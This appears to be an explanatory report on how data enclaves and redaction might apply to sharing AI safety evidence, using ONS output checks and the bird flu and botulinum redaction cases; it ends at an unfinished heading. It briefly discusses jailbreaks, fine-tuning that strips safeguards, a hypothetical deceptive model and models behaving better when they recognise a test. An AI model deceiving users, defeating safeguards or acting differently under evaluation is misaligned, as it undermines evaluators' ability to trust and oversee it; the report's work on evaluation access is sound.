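# Data enclaves, redaction and AI safety evidence held in weights, prompts and code

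## How data enclaves and redaction work, and what counts as AI safety evidence

A data enclave is a secure room or remote computer system where approved researchers analyse confidential data. Only checked results may leave it. Statistical agencies run enclaves because the records researchers most want, such as incomes, illnesses and school histories, are often the ones the agencies must keep private. In the UK, enclaves are usually called trusted research environments. Redaction is simpler. An author publishes a finding but removes the details that would let others misuse or repeat it. Biologists have done this with work on dangerous pathogens and toxins.

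*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Some of that evidence is also dangerous to publish. A developer, the company that builds a model, may have proof that the model can help with a cyberattack. An evaluator, an outside body that tests models or reviews claims about them, may want to check that proof, and neither wants it published online. Whether an enclave or a redacted paper would suit them depends on how each arrangement works and what the proof consists of.

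### One project through a data enclave

Suppose an economist wants to know how income varies with qualifications, and the records are in the Secure Research Service, the data enclave of Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The service had 868 active projects in July 2026.

The economist first needs personal approval. The ONS requires either a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The economist then takes a training course and a test, agrees to a declaration to protect confidentiality, and is normally listed on a public register. Full accreditation lasts five years.

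The project needs its own approval. Reviewers assess whether it is feasible and ethical, the data owners must agree, and a panel decides whether to accredit it. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider each application, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. In the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days, including the time researchers spent on it, and the ONS then took a median of 17 more to make the data available.

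The economist never receives a copy of the records. They work on a terminal in an ONS office, in a "SafePod" (a small secure room, usually at a university), or, if the data owners allow it, over an approved link from their own office or home. The ONS forbids access from abroad, bans phones except for receiving login codes, and monitors use continuously. It also strips identifying details from the records, which the economist analyses with ordinary statistical software.

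When the economist has a table worth publishing and asks to take it out, staff must first review it, which is called an output check. Over the same year, the median check took five working days. In the final quarter it took 11, which the ONS attributed to limited resources in the team.

These steps follow a framework known as the Five Safes. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs*, a manual for people who do output checks, credit it to Felix Ritchie, who devised it at the ONS around 2006. Its parts are:

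- **Safe people:** researchers have the training and the motives to use the data properly.
- **Safe projects:** the work is legitimate research with a public benefit.
- **Safe settings:** the room or system prevents unauthorised use.
- **Safe data:** the records carry no more identifying detail than the work needs.
- **Safe outputs:** what leaves does not expose anyone.

The framework's website, Five Safes, stresses that an agency has to judge the five together. For instance, a file that anyone may download has no control over people or settings, so all its protection has to come from the data.

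### Checking a table

A table of totals can still reveal confidential information. Griffiths and colleagues imagine an industry of two companies with a published turnover of £1,000,000. Company A knows that its own turnover is £400,000, so it can work out that its rival's is £600,000. If there were a third company, A could work out only the combined turnover of the other two. Any figure therefore needs at least three cases behind it. Data owners set thresholds anywhere from three to 30, and the ONS default is ten. Nobody has proved that ten is right, and Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem.

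Safe Researcher Training's course material, *Statistical disclosure control* (2025), includes a practice table that the economist could have produced. It sorts 150 people by highest qualification and income quartile.

| Income quarter | Postgraduate | Degree | College | School | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Second | 1 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
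| Highest | 18 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 39 | 45 | 22 | 16 |

The Department for Education (DfE) applies the threshold of ten to most of its own records in the enclave, under its *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026). Counts from one to nine may not leave the enclave, zeros usually may, and the researcher must recalculate every total from the cells that remain. This rule blanks nine of the table's 20 cells. Recalculating the totals stops readers from working out the missing counts. In the "School" column, for example, if the economist blanked the 9 but left the total at 22, any reader could subtract the remaining 13 to recover the 9. With the new totals, the table covers 109 people and leaves out the other 41.

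The trainers recommend a less wasteful method, which is to redesign the table. The new table combines degrees with postgraduate degrees and "School" with "None", and splits income into a lower and an upper half. The counts become 10 and 57 for graduates, 26 and 19 for college, and 38 and 0 for everyone else. The table again includes all 150 people, and no count falls between one and nine.

The remaining zero shows that all 38 people without a college education have incomes in the lower half, which is a fact about each of them, however large the group. Checkers call this class disclosure. Whether it does harm depends on context. The trainers compare "no-one in Shetland earns over £50,000/year" with the same sentence about £500 million, and no rule about counts can distinguish them. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the guidance of another British data enclave, bars all counts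 below ten, including zero. The ONS prefers what practitioners call a principles-based approach, in which ten is the starting point and a researcher may argue for an exception, which needs the data owner's permission.

It is even harder to catch disclosure from two tables that are each safe alone. In another of the training examples, one table has 21 people aged 50 to 54 in the lower socio-economic group, and a second table, limited to people without diabetes, has 17. Both numbers pass, but subtracting one from the other reveals that four people in the group have diabetes. Safe Researcher Training acknowledges that this problem has no theoretical solution and suggests higher thresholds. The tool that Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) present in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* runs the routine tests while a researcher works, but it does not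 compare one table with another, and a "pass" means only that a result has met the minimum before a person looks at it.

### Redaction, and the other kind of enclave

Blanking a cell in a table is redaction on a very small scale, but the agency keeps the full records, and another approved researcher can examine them. Readers of a redacted paper have no such access unless someone arranges it.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that full records of a developer's internal tests could reveal details about particular pathogens or about weak points in a model's safeguards. They suggest that companies redact sensitive information that is not core to the results. This assumes that the remaining information still supports the results.

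The same paper recommends "secure enclaves", a phrase that here refers to hardware. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, which is easily confused with "trusted research environment", the British name for a data enclave. In a data enclave, the agency running the system can see everything, and its staff guard the records against careless or dishonest researchers. A hardware enclave can produce an attestation, a signed report that proves which software it is running, but it has no staff to check the results before they leave. A data enclave could in principle use such processors.

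### What AI safety evidence is made of

A safety claim about an AI model usually concerns what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The claim is often based on an artifact, a digital object that contains the finding and can be copied exactly. The main kinds here are weights, prompts and code.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model. Suppose researchers claim that a certain kind of training makes a model deceive its users. They would show this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset, that changes its weights. The most direct evidence for the claim would be the weights of the resulting deceptive model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of openly released models, points out that nobody can recall weights after release.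 Safeguards inside the weights can't be relied on to stay there either. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the techniques that developers use to make open models resist misuse.

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. One kind of prompt evidence is a jailbreak, a passage that makes a model ignore its safety training. Anyone can confirm that the safeguard fails by pasting in the passage. Another kind is a hazardous test question. To find out whether a model could help make a pathogen more dangerous, an evaluator has to ask it something specific, and a well-made question may tell a reader what to look for even without an answer.

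Evidence can also be code. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the convincing proof is a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Another example is a training script, which contains the instructions for fine-tuning a model. A reader with the script, the training data and a suitable starting model may be able to produce the deceptive model above without receiving its weights.

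How much of this an evaluator can examine depends on their level of access, which researchers describe with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see or change some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter all the internals: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values computed while handling a query) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each number would alter the result).

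Papers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Casper and colleagues also define two kinds of access that matter for enclaves, and an evaluator could have either without the other. With "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights, which is close to the economist's position with the income records. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around a model, including source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

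### What a data enclave takes for granted

The economist's project went smoothly because several things were true of it that nobody had to arrange.

In a data enclave, the individual records are sensitive, and researchers visit to produce outputs from them. Checkers treat an attempt to take the records themselves as an abuse or a mistake. Practitioners told Griffiths and colleagues about bad requests, including one for a whole dataset disguised as a table with 100 columns.

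Removing the small counts made the result harmless, and a checker could confirm that by reading it. Enclaves try to keep outputs easy to check in this way. *Requesting release of research outputs*, the guidance from the health-records enclave OpenSAFELY, limits a released file to 5,000 rows and advises researchers to submit the counts behind a chart because a checker can review them more easily than the picture. The ONS lets researchers use machine learning if the output is a table, chart, written report or code, but it does not let model files leave.

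Hosting the analysis took few computing resources. The ONS software list consists of programs that run on an office computer, including R, Stata, SPSS and Python, and the service asks project teams to keep their storage small. Producing one more table of incomes takes staff time at the agency but very little computing.

Finally, a second accredited economist could repeat the work by applying for the same records, running the same code and comparing the tables. The ONS tells researchers to export the code needed to reproduce their results, and it can reopen a closed project with every file unchanged if a journal's referees raise questions.

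## Why weights, prompts and code break different assumptions of an enclave

The economist's table can leave the enclave while the income records stay behind, because the two are separate. Some AI safety evidence can be separated just as easily. For example, a model's test score can leave without the model. A jailbreak can't be split this way, because anyone who receives the text as proof that a safeguard fails can also use it to defeat the safeguard.

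### Ideas, data and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely showing that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one.

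Redaction suits data hazards, since an author can remove dangerous data, such as a sequence, and still report the finding, but it does little about idea hazards, where the finding itself is dangerous. In the earlier example of the deceptive model, the discovery that a certain kind of training produces deception is an idea, while the training examples and the resulting weights are data. Withholding the data protects people only if a reader who knows the idea would struggle to produce similar data, and only experiments can show whether that is the case.

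Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to facts that are already public increases a risk. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. A paper that names the program in which a model found a flaw shortens that search, even if it leaves out the exploit. Concealment can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A visible gap in a safety report may likewise show an attacker where to look.

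### Copying and bundling

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) examines how people can use sensitive information for an agreed purpose and no other, a goal it calls structured transparency. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without learning what is in it.

One obstacle to sharing information is the copy problem. A person who receives information can usually reuse it or pass it on, and only law and reputation discourage them. Another is the bundling problem, which is that the fact someone wants to share often comes with others they would rather keep private. A driver's licence proves the holder's age but also shows everything else printed on it, and a bar would not accept a date of birth cut out of the licence.

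The bundling problem is severe for AI evidence. Suppose a developer publishes only the share of dangerous requests that its model refused. To trust that number, an evaluator would want to see the requests, the answers and the scoring rules, and to know which version of the model produced the answers. The requests might be hazardous, and the answers more so. Trask and colleagues warn that redaction works poorly on such material. They give the example of an MRI scan, where it is hard to remove personal information without damaging what a cancer researcher needs. Weights are even harder to redact because, while a checker can blank a small count in a table, developers have no reliable way to blank only the numbers behind a dangerous skill.

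A trusted third party can examine the whole bundle and report only the answer, much as a statistical agency's staff do. But the third party then knows everything in the bundle, so someone has to oversee it. This is the third obstacle, the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes another, the edit problem, in which whoever holds the information can alter it before passing it on. A statistical agency has little reason to doctor income records, but a developer under review could gain from submitting a better-behaved model than the one it sells.

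Trask and colleagues are optimistic that cryptography and secure hardware will help with bundling and oversight, but they think the copy problem "can never truly be solved". A data enclave avoids this problem by never handing over a copy, which works as long as whatever is worth copying stays inside.

### Using a model without holding it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a policy for models on the same principle. A file of weights is information that people can copy, but on the right computer it is also a tool. Developers who ask only what to publish and what to withhold treat it only as information. That approach works for facts, because an author can state one and omit another, but it works badly for "how to" information, because any description detailed enough to make a technology usable also permits harmful uses.

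Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The missing code blocked harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and users who found a substitute online could use the full chatbot for either.

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it through a controlled interface. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane suggests that researchers could still study the model's internals by sending the developer an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. This is close to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described.

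A form of enclave already works for ordinary company data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of the French video platform Dailymotion. The company gave outside researchers mock data for writing their code, then reviewed the code and let it run on the real records. Without seeing those records, the researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote suggestive videos. Beers and Toner conclude that AI companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access, but they acknowledge that in such projects so far, the owner could veto any question.

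The main political objection to structured access is that the developer holds this veto. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer controls access to its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the system instead. Shevlane had anticipated the objection and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

Structured access protects only what is on the server. This limit matters more for prompts, because anyone who types a jailbreak already has it.

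### What the evaluator hides from the developer

The economist had no secrets from the statistical agency. An AI evaluator may have several. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty in terms of sets. Each side has a set of things it wants to keep private and a set of things it requires from the other. If one side's private set overlaps with the other's required set, there is a privacy problem. If this happens in both directions, the problem is mutual. Their lists, in brief, are these:

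| | Wants to keep private | Requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact model version, methods of generating answers, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and has good security |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods, scoring measures | Identity of the model version, a version without safeguards, datasets, probabilities of each next word, internals, details of architecture and training |

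Evaluators hide their questions because some are hazardous and because any question loses its value if it ends up in a model's training data. They may also need to protect their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the cars' emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

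A developer may have no wish to see the evaluator's test questions, but monitoring the evaluator to check that it is keeping to the agreement can reveal them. Most outside tests run through the developer's API, which lets other people's programs send queries to a hosted model. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no record of queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, were wary enough to test OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and hold back the fully private set.

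One possible remedy is a neutral intermediary, similar to a statistical agency, that sees both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. This would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography and hardware enclaves might reduce the need for trust, and could eventually allow a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights.

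One argument against so much secrecy is that developers can help evaluators test their models. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then waste time rediscovering what the developer knows. This seems right for hazardous test questions, since a developer can explain how to get the best performance from its model without seeing the questions. It is less convincing for methods, where the evaluator may not know what to ask.

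### What a size limit can stop

An enclave can limit the size of outgoing files, which controls what leaves without anyone having to read it. How well this works depends almost entirely on the kind of artifact.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at one gigabit per second takes about two hours and 13 minutes. If the enclave released only a megabyte a day, copying it would take around 2,700 years. Anthropic protects its own weights this way. In May 2025 it described limits on outbound traffic that take advantage of the files' size, and it expected eventually to make the limits strict enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught.

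Suppose a jailbreak is 200 tokens long, with each token (a word or word fragment) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Picking one token takes about 16.6 bits, so the whole prompt needs at most 3,322 bits, or 415 bytes. In English it would be roughly 150 words, which a person could memorise. By comparison, the practice table of incomes and qualifications takes about 150 bytes as plain text. At 20 bytes a row, a file at OpenSAFELY's limit of 5,000 rows could hold about 240 of these prompts.

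Code and small fine-tuning files fall in between. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. To adjust 160 grids of weights, each 8,192 by 8,192, an adapter could store two smaller grids for each one, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which multiply together to give the change to the whole grid. That comes to 42 million numbers, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each.

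| Artifact | Example | Size | Time at one gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 200 tokens | 415 bytes | 3 millionths of a second |
| Code | 500 lines of 40 characters | 20 kilobytes | 0.2 thousandths of a second |
| Fine-tuning data | 100 examples of 1,000 characters | 100 kilobytes | 0.8 thousandths of a second |
| Adapter | 42 million numbers | 84 megabytes | 0.7 seconds |
| Weights | 1 trillion numbers | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes |

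A limit of one megabyte per file would stop the weights and this adapter, but not the prompt, the code, the training examples or a much smaller adapter. An adapter that changed a single grid, using strips only one number wide, would take up 33 kilobytes. Experiments would again be needed to show whether such a small file can produce a dangerous behaviour.

UK Biobank, a large data enclave with health data on about 500,000 volunteers, recently considered a size limit for ordinary records. In April 2026 it found some of its data for sale on a Chinese website. Its systems blocked downloads of the original files, but nobody checked the files that researchers exported as results. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible modified the data before exporting it. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, closed the research platform and announced "a strict limit on the size of files" leaving it. By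 June the plan had changed, and UK Biobank would keep the platform closed until it had a system to check the outputs themselves (*Oversight Committee Report*, 2026). According to a later notice, *UKB-RAP*, it planned to readmit researchers from September, at first with no downloads. A limited number of manual checks would follow, then automated ones by early 2027.

A content check makes sense for health records because a checker can learn to recognise a row of patient data. To check a prompt, though, the checker needs to know what the text does to a model.

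### Which assumptions fail

The table below applies the assumptions behind the economist's project to each artifact in an enclave run by the developer. One of these assumptions is that visitors have nothing to hide from their host.

| A data enclave assumes that | Weights | Prompts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result can leave without the hazard | True of test scores; false if the result is a new model | True of scores on secret questions; false of a jailbreak | True of a general description; false of a working exploit |
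| A checker can judge the result by reading it | False | Partly true: the text is short, but its effect depends on the model | Partly true: an expert can read it, but may miss what it does |
| Hosting needs little computing | False for large models | False if the model is large | True of many exploits; often false of training scripts |
| A second researcher can repeat the work | Only if the developer keeps that version | Only if the developer keeps that version | Only with the same target software, or the same data and starting model |
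| The visitor has nothing to hide | True: the weights belong to the host | False of secret test questions | False if the code reveals the evaluator's methods |

Weights come closest to the income records when the question is about a model that already exists. The weights stay inside the enclave, evaluators run tests on them, and the scores come out. This doesn't work when the evidence is a model the researchers made, such as the deceptive one, because they would be asking to export its weights, which no checker can read. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* lets only summary results leave, such as aggregated statistics and graphs, and a file of weights is not a summary. The researchers could leave their model in the enclave for others to examine, if someone paid for the computing.

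A checker can read a prompt, but must then decide what to release. The agency made the economist's table safe by combining categories, and the table was still useful. Blurring the wording of a jailbreak will probably leave the evaluator with text that either no longer works, and so proves nothing, or still works and is still dangerous. The checker has also read the jailbreak, which is a small version of the recursive oversight problem. Secret test questions are much easier to handle because the score can be released while the questions stay in the enclave, although the host might read them there.

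Data enclaves usually treat code as safe to export, but this can go wrong even with health records. UK Biobank has had to pursue researchers who accidentally included participants' data when they posted their analysis code online, as journals often require. An enclave can reduce that risk by not giving researchers their own copy of the data. This doesn't help with an exploit, because the code itself is dangerous and may run on an ordinary laptop.

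### How much a leaky exit matters

Data enclaves have never been able to control what people remember. An economist can leave remembering a famous person's income, and agencies rely on training, declarations and penalties to stop them from repeating it. Under the Five Safes framework, strong controls on people can make up for weak controls on outputs. An AI enclave could therefore admit fewer people and impose stricter obligations on them.

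The comparison is limited because the economist remembers only a tiny part of the dataset, whereas an evaluator who remembers a jailbreak has all of it. Controls on people also fail. In two of the UK Biobank cases, according to the lead researchers, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could then ban the institutions and get the listings removed, but a jailbreak posted online would still be useful to anyone who had read it before it was taken down.

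Prompts can expire, which gives them one advantage over health records. Shevlane points out that a developer can change a hosted model after release or withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. If a jailbreak works on only one version, the evaluator can report it privately, wait for the fix and then publish. The finding might need no redaction beyond that delay. Delay would not be enough if the prompt also worked on other companies' models, or on one whose weights people had already downloaded. Expiry also makes the evidence harder to check, because a second evaluator can't confirm the original failure unless the developer keeps the old version running.

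Many AI safety findings can be reported without hazardous detail. An evaluator can report that a model behaves better when it appears to recognise a test, or that a safeguard failed in a certain share of attempts, and leave out the prompts. Readers can act on such findings, and attackers learn little from them except that an attack is possible. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of sharing information can far outweigh the harm. He also observes that rules restricting information have often served special interests, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to decide what a safety report leaves out.

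## Redaction in biology: bird flu, botulinum toxin and AI-designed proteins

In late 2011 the US government asked an outside board what two papers on bird flu should leave out. The board recommended heavy redaction, then changed its mind, and the journals published both papers with their methods and data. In 2013 another journal published the discovery of a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist every antitoxin, with details redacted. It took other scientists until late 2014 to show that an existing antitoxin worked. The most recent case, from 2025, is the closest to AI safety evidence because it concerns data and code rather than microbes.

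### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of influenza that spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Health officials worried that it might evolve to spread between people, but nobody knew whether it could. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH did not learn that the results might be dangerous until the papers reached the journals.

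The government passed the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. Its members unanimously advised the journals to report that the virus could become transmissible among mammals, but to omit the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted the journals to publish the idea and withhold the data. They called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The journals did not have to follow the advice.

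The people who track flu viruses in animals might need the redacted details, so on 20 December 2011 the government announced that it was also working on secure access for "those with a legitimate need", which is roughly what a data enclave provides. A month later, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

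### How limiting circulation brought in export controls

The secure system never opened, and export control was part of the reason. Export control laws restrict sending technology with military uses abroad, and they can cover information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt. But Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in WRVO's April 2012 radio report *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* that the exemption lasts only while scientists share their results openly. Once the two teams agreed to limit circulation, they lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls applied.

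The teams could then no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad, including some of the experts the plan was meant to serve. When the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special licences from both governments. They were given printed copies and had to hand them back.

In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) had found another obstacle, an international agreement under which countries supply flu samples and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these countries might have seen restricted results as a breach and become less willing to send samples. A WHO panel recommended publishing both papers without redaction.

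Michael Imperiale, a member of the US board, told WRVO that officials had ruled out a system "for only some people and not others" because of legal and security problems. That left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board's official explanation for changing its mind instead emphasised clearer manuscripts, new data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified briefing. The board never said how much each factor mattered, so the reversal can't be attributed to the law alone.

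### The 12-to-6 vote

The board backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously. It backed publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions by 12 votes to 6, after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides, which in brief are these:

| Question | The 12 | The 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the Fouchier paper? | No. The modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. They spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain they came from. |
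| Would publication help public health? | It might, by improving the tracking of flu viruses and decisions about vaccine stockpiles. | Not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. |
| What about international cooperation? | It depends on free exchange of information, and redaction could damage it. | It is essential, but publication was still unlikely to bring its full benefits in the near term. |

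The minority also argued that the tracking system was too poor to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

The first row of the table shows a disagreement about a fact: how dangerous the virus was. All 18 members had read the full manuscript and could question its author, but they still disagreed. Confidential access to a document lets experts judge a claim, but they may need to run tests before they can agree on it. Reviewers of AI evidence are in the board's position if they can read a developer's unredacted report, and in a better one if they can also test the model.

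Both sides also agreed that the country still needed a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need for them. Even the majority advised withholding any further details that would help someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

Dutch officials kept their export restrictions in place, and in April Fouchier still could not submit his revised paper. He and his lawyers argued that the work was basic research and therefore exempt. Both journals eventually published. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks, decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers.

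The H5N1 case therefore offers no evidence about how well redaction works, because nobody tried it. It does suggest that a promise of restricted access needs legal work before anyone relies on it. Depending on the country and the artifact, a developer that wants to show a dangerous exploit to an evaluator abroad may face stricter rules for sharing it privately than for publishing it.

### Botulinum "type H"

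Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had identified seven types, A to G, and antitoxins now exist for all of them. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health later examined a sample from a sick baby and found a strain that made an apparently new type, which they called H. In their tests, the available antitoxins didn't stop it.

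The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery in October 2013. Its editors normally require authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but they let Arnon's team withhold this one because it might help someone make the toxin. They planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. David Hooper, one of the editors, told Helen Branswell, writing in *Scientific American*, that the finding was important enough to announce promptly. Fouchier thought the team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything.

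One of the journal's reviewers had given similar advice, according to NPR (2014), the US public radio network. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value to medicine or biodefence without it. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two, until countermeasures were ready, and then publishing everything.

Federal officials had not asked for the redaction. At a meeting in May 2012 they asked for the strain, to test the country's stockpiled treatments against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first requested the strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. In September 2012 an NIH official warned Arnon that if the "unproductive conversations" continued he would "declare defeat". The California department told the media that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, but later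 admitted that this was untrue.

Other laboratories had no more success. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone build a weapon, and said even part of it would have helped hospitals recognise patients with the new toxin. He also suspected "type H" might just be a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could properly judge the discovery without the materials. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected Arnon's team to share it.

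Keeping the sequence secret was also hard work. Arnon pointed out to the editors that anyone could request it under California's public records law, and he worried about hackers. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. NPR used the same records law to obtain internal emails about the case. A government AI evaluator that stores jailbreaks or hazardous test questions may have to plan for similar requests.

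When the CDC finally had the strain, its scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin against existing antitoxins in mice and in cultured nerve cells, and found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. The toxin was a hybrid, as Rummel had suspected. In an interview with NPR, Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared it to a Swiss Army knife. The "scissors", which do the damage, resembled type F, but the "handle", which the immune system recognises, was very similar to type A, so antibodies against type A blocked the toxin.

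Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC work, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that her guess was that the California team had used an older and weaker antitoxin. If she was right, no reader could have found the error by studying the redacted paper, and another laboratory had to repeat the test to find it. Johnson's laboratory could have repeated it with only the sequence, because it had the skills to make and purify the toxin. The CDC waited over two years for the strain and had its answer within a year of receiving it.

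### Keim's verdict

The CDC and Wisconsin results appeared in June 2015 with a commentary by Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of NSABB. According to CIDRAP, Keim thought much of the process had gone well. He said the California team had recognised the danger and acted on it without being told to. He thought the journal had found a good solution, since the redacted paper warned people about the toxin without helping anyone make it. He also noted that the strain had eventually gone to federally vetted researchers, who could test the original claim while the strain was kept from people who might misuse it.

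He was harsher about the delay. He and others thought Arnon's team could have sent out the strain sooner, perhaps even before publishing. With public health at stake, he wrote, it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives". He also objected that the team had withheld the sequence completely. It could have shared the sequence confidentially under material transfer agreements, the contracts that laboratories sign when they exchange samples. Instead, other scientists had to determine it again. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, once they had learned from the CDC that an antitoxin worked.

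Keim suggested two ways to stop researchers from using secrecy to hold back their rivals in future. A third party with no stake in the work could handle the data, or a "sunset clause" could require its release after a time. The California department replied that it rarely discovered anything important to national security and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat.

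Keim's praise and his criticism are compatible because they concern different readers. The public still got the warning, which was all it needed, but the redaction kept specialists from checking whether the warning was true until they had the strain. The redaction looks excessive now because the toxin was treatable. If the original tests had been right, the same delay would have held up work on an antitoxin.

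AI companies and researchers could publish warnings with the same weakness. If a developer reports that a model can help with a biological attack but withholds the questions, the answers and the model, readers cannot tell whether the test was badly designed. A false alarm might lead governments to restrict something harmless, and a false reassurance could be worse.

### Tiered access to the protein-design data

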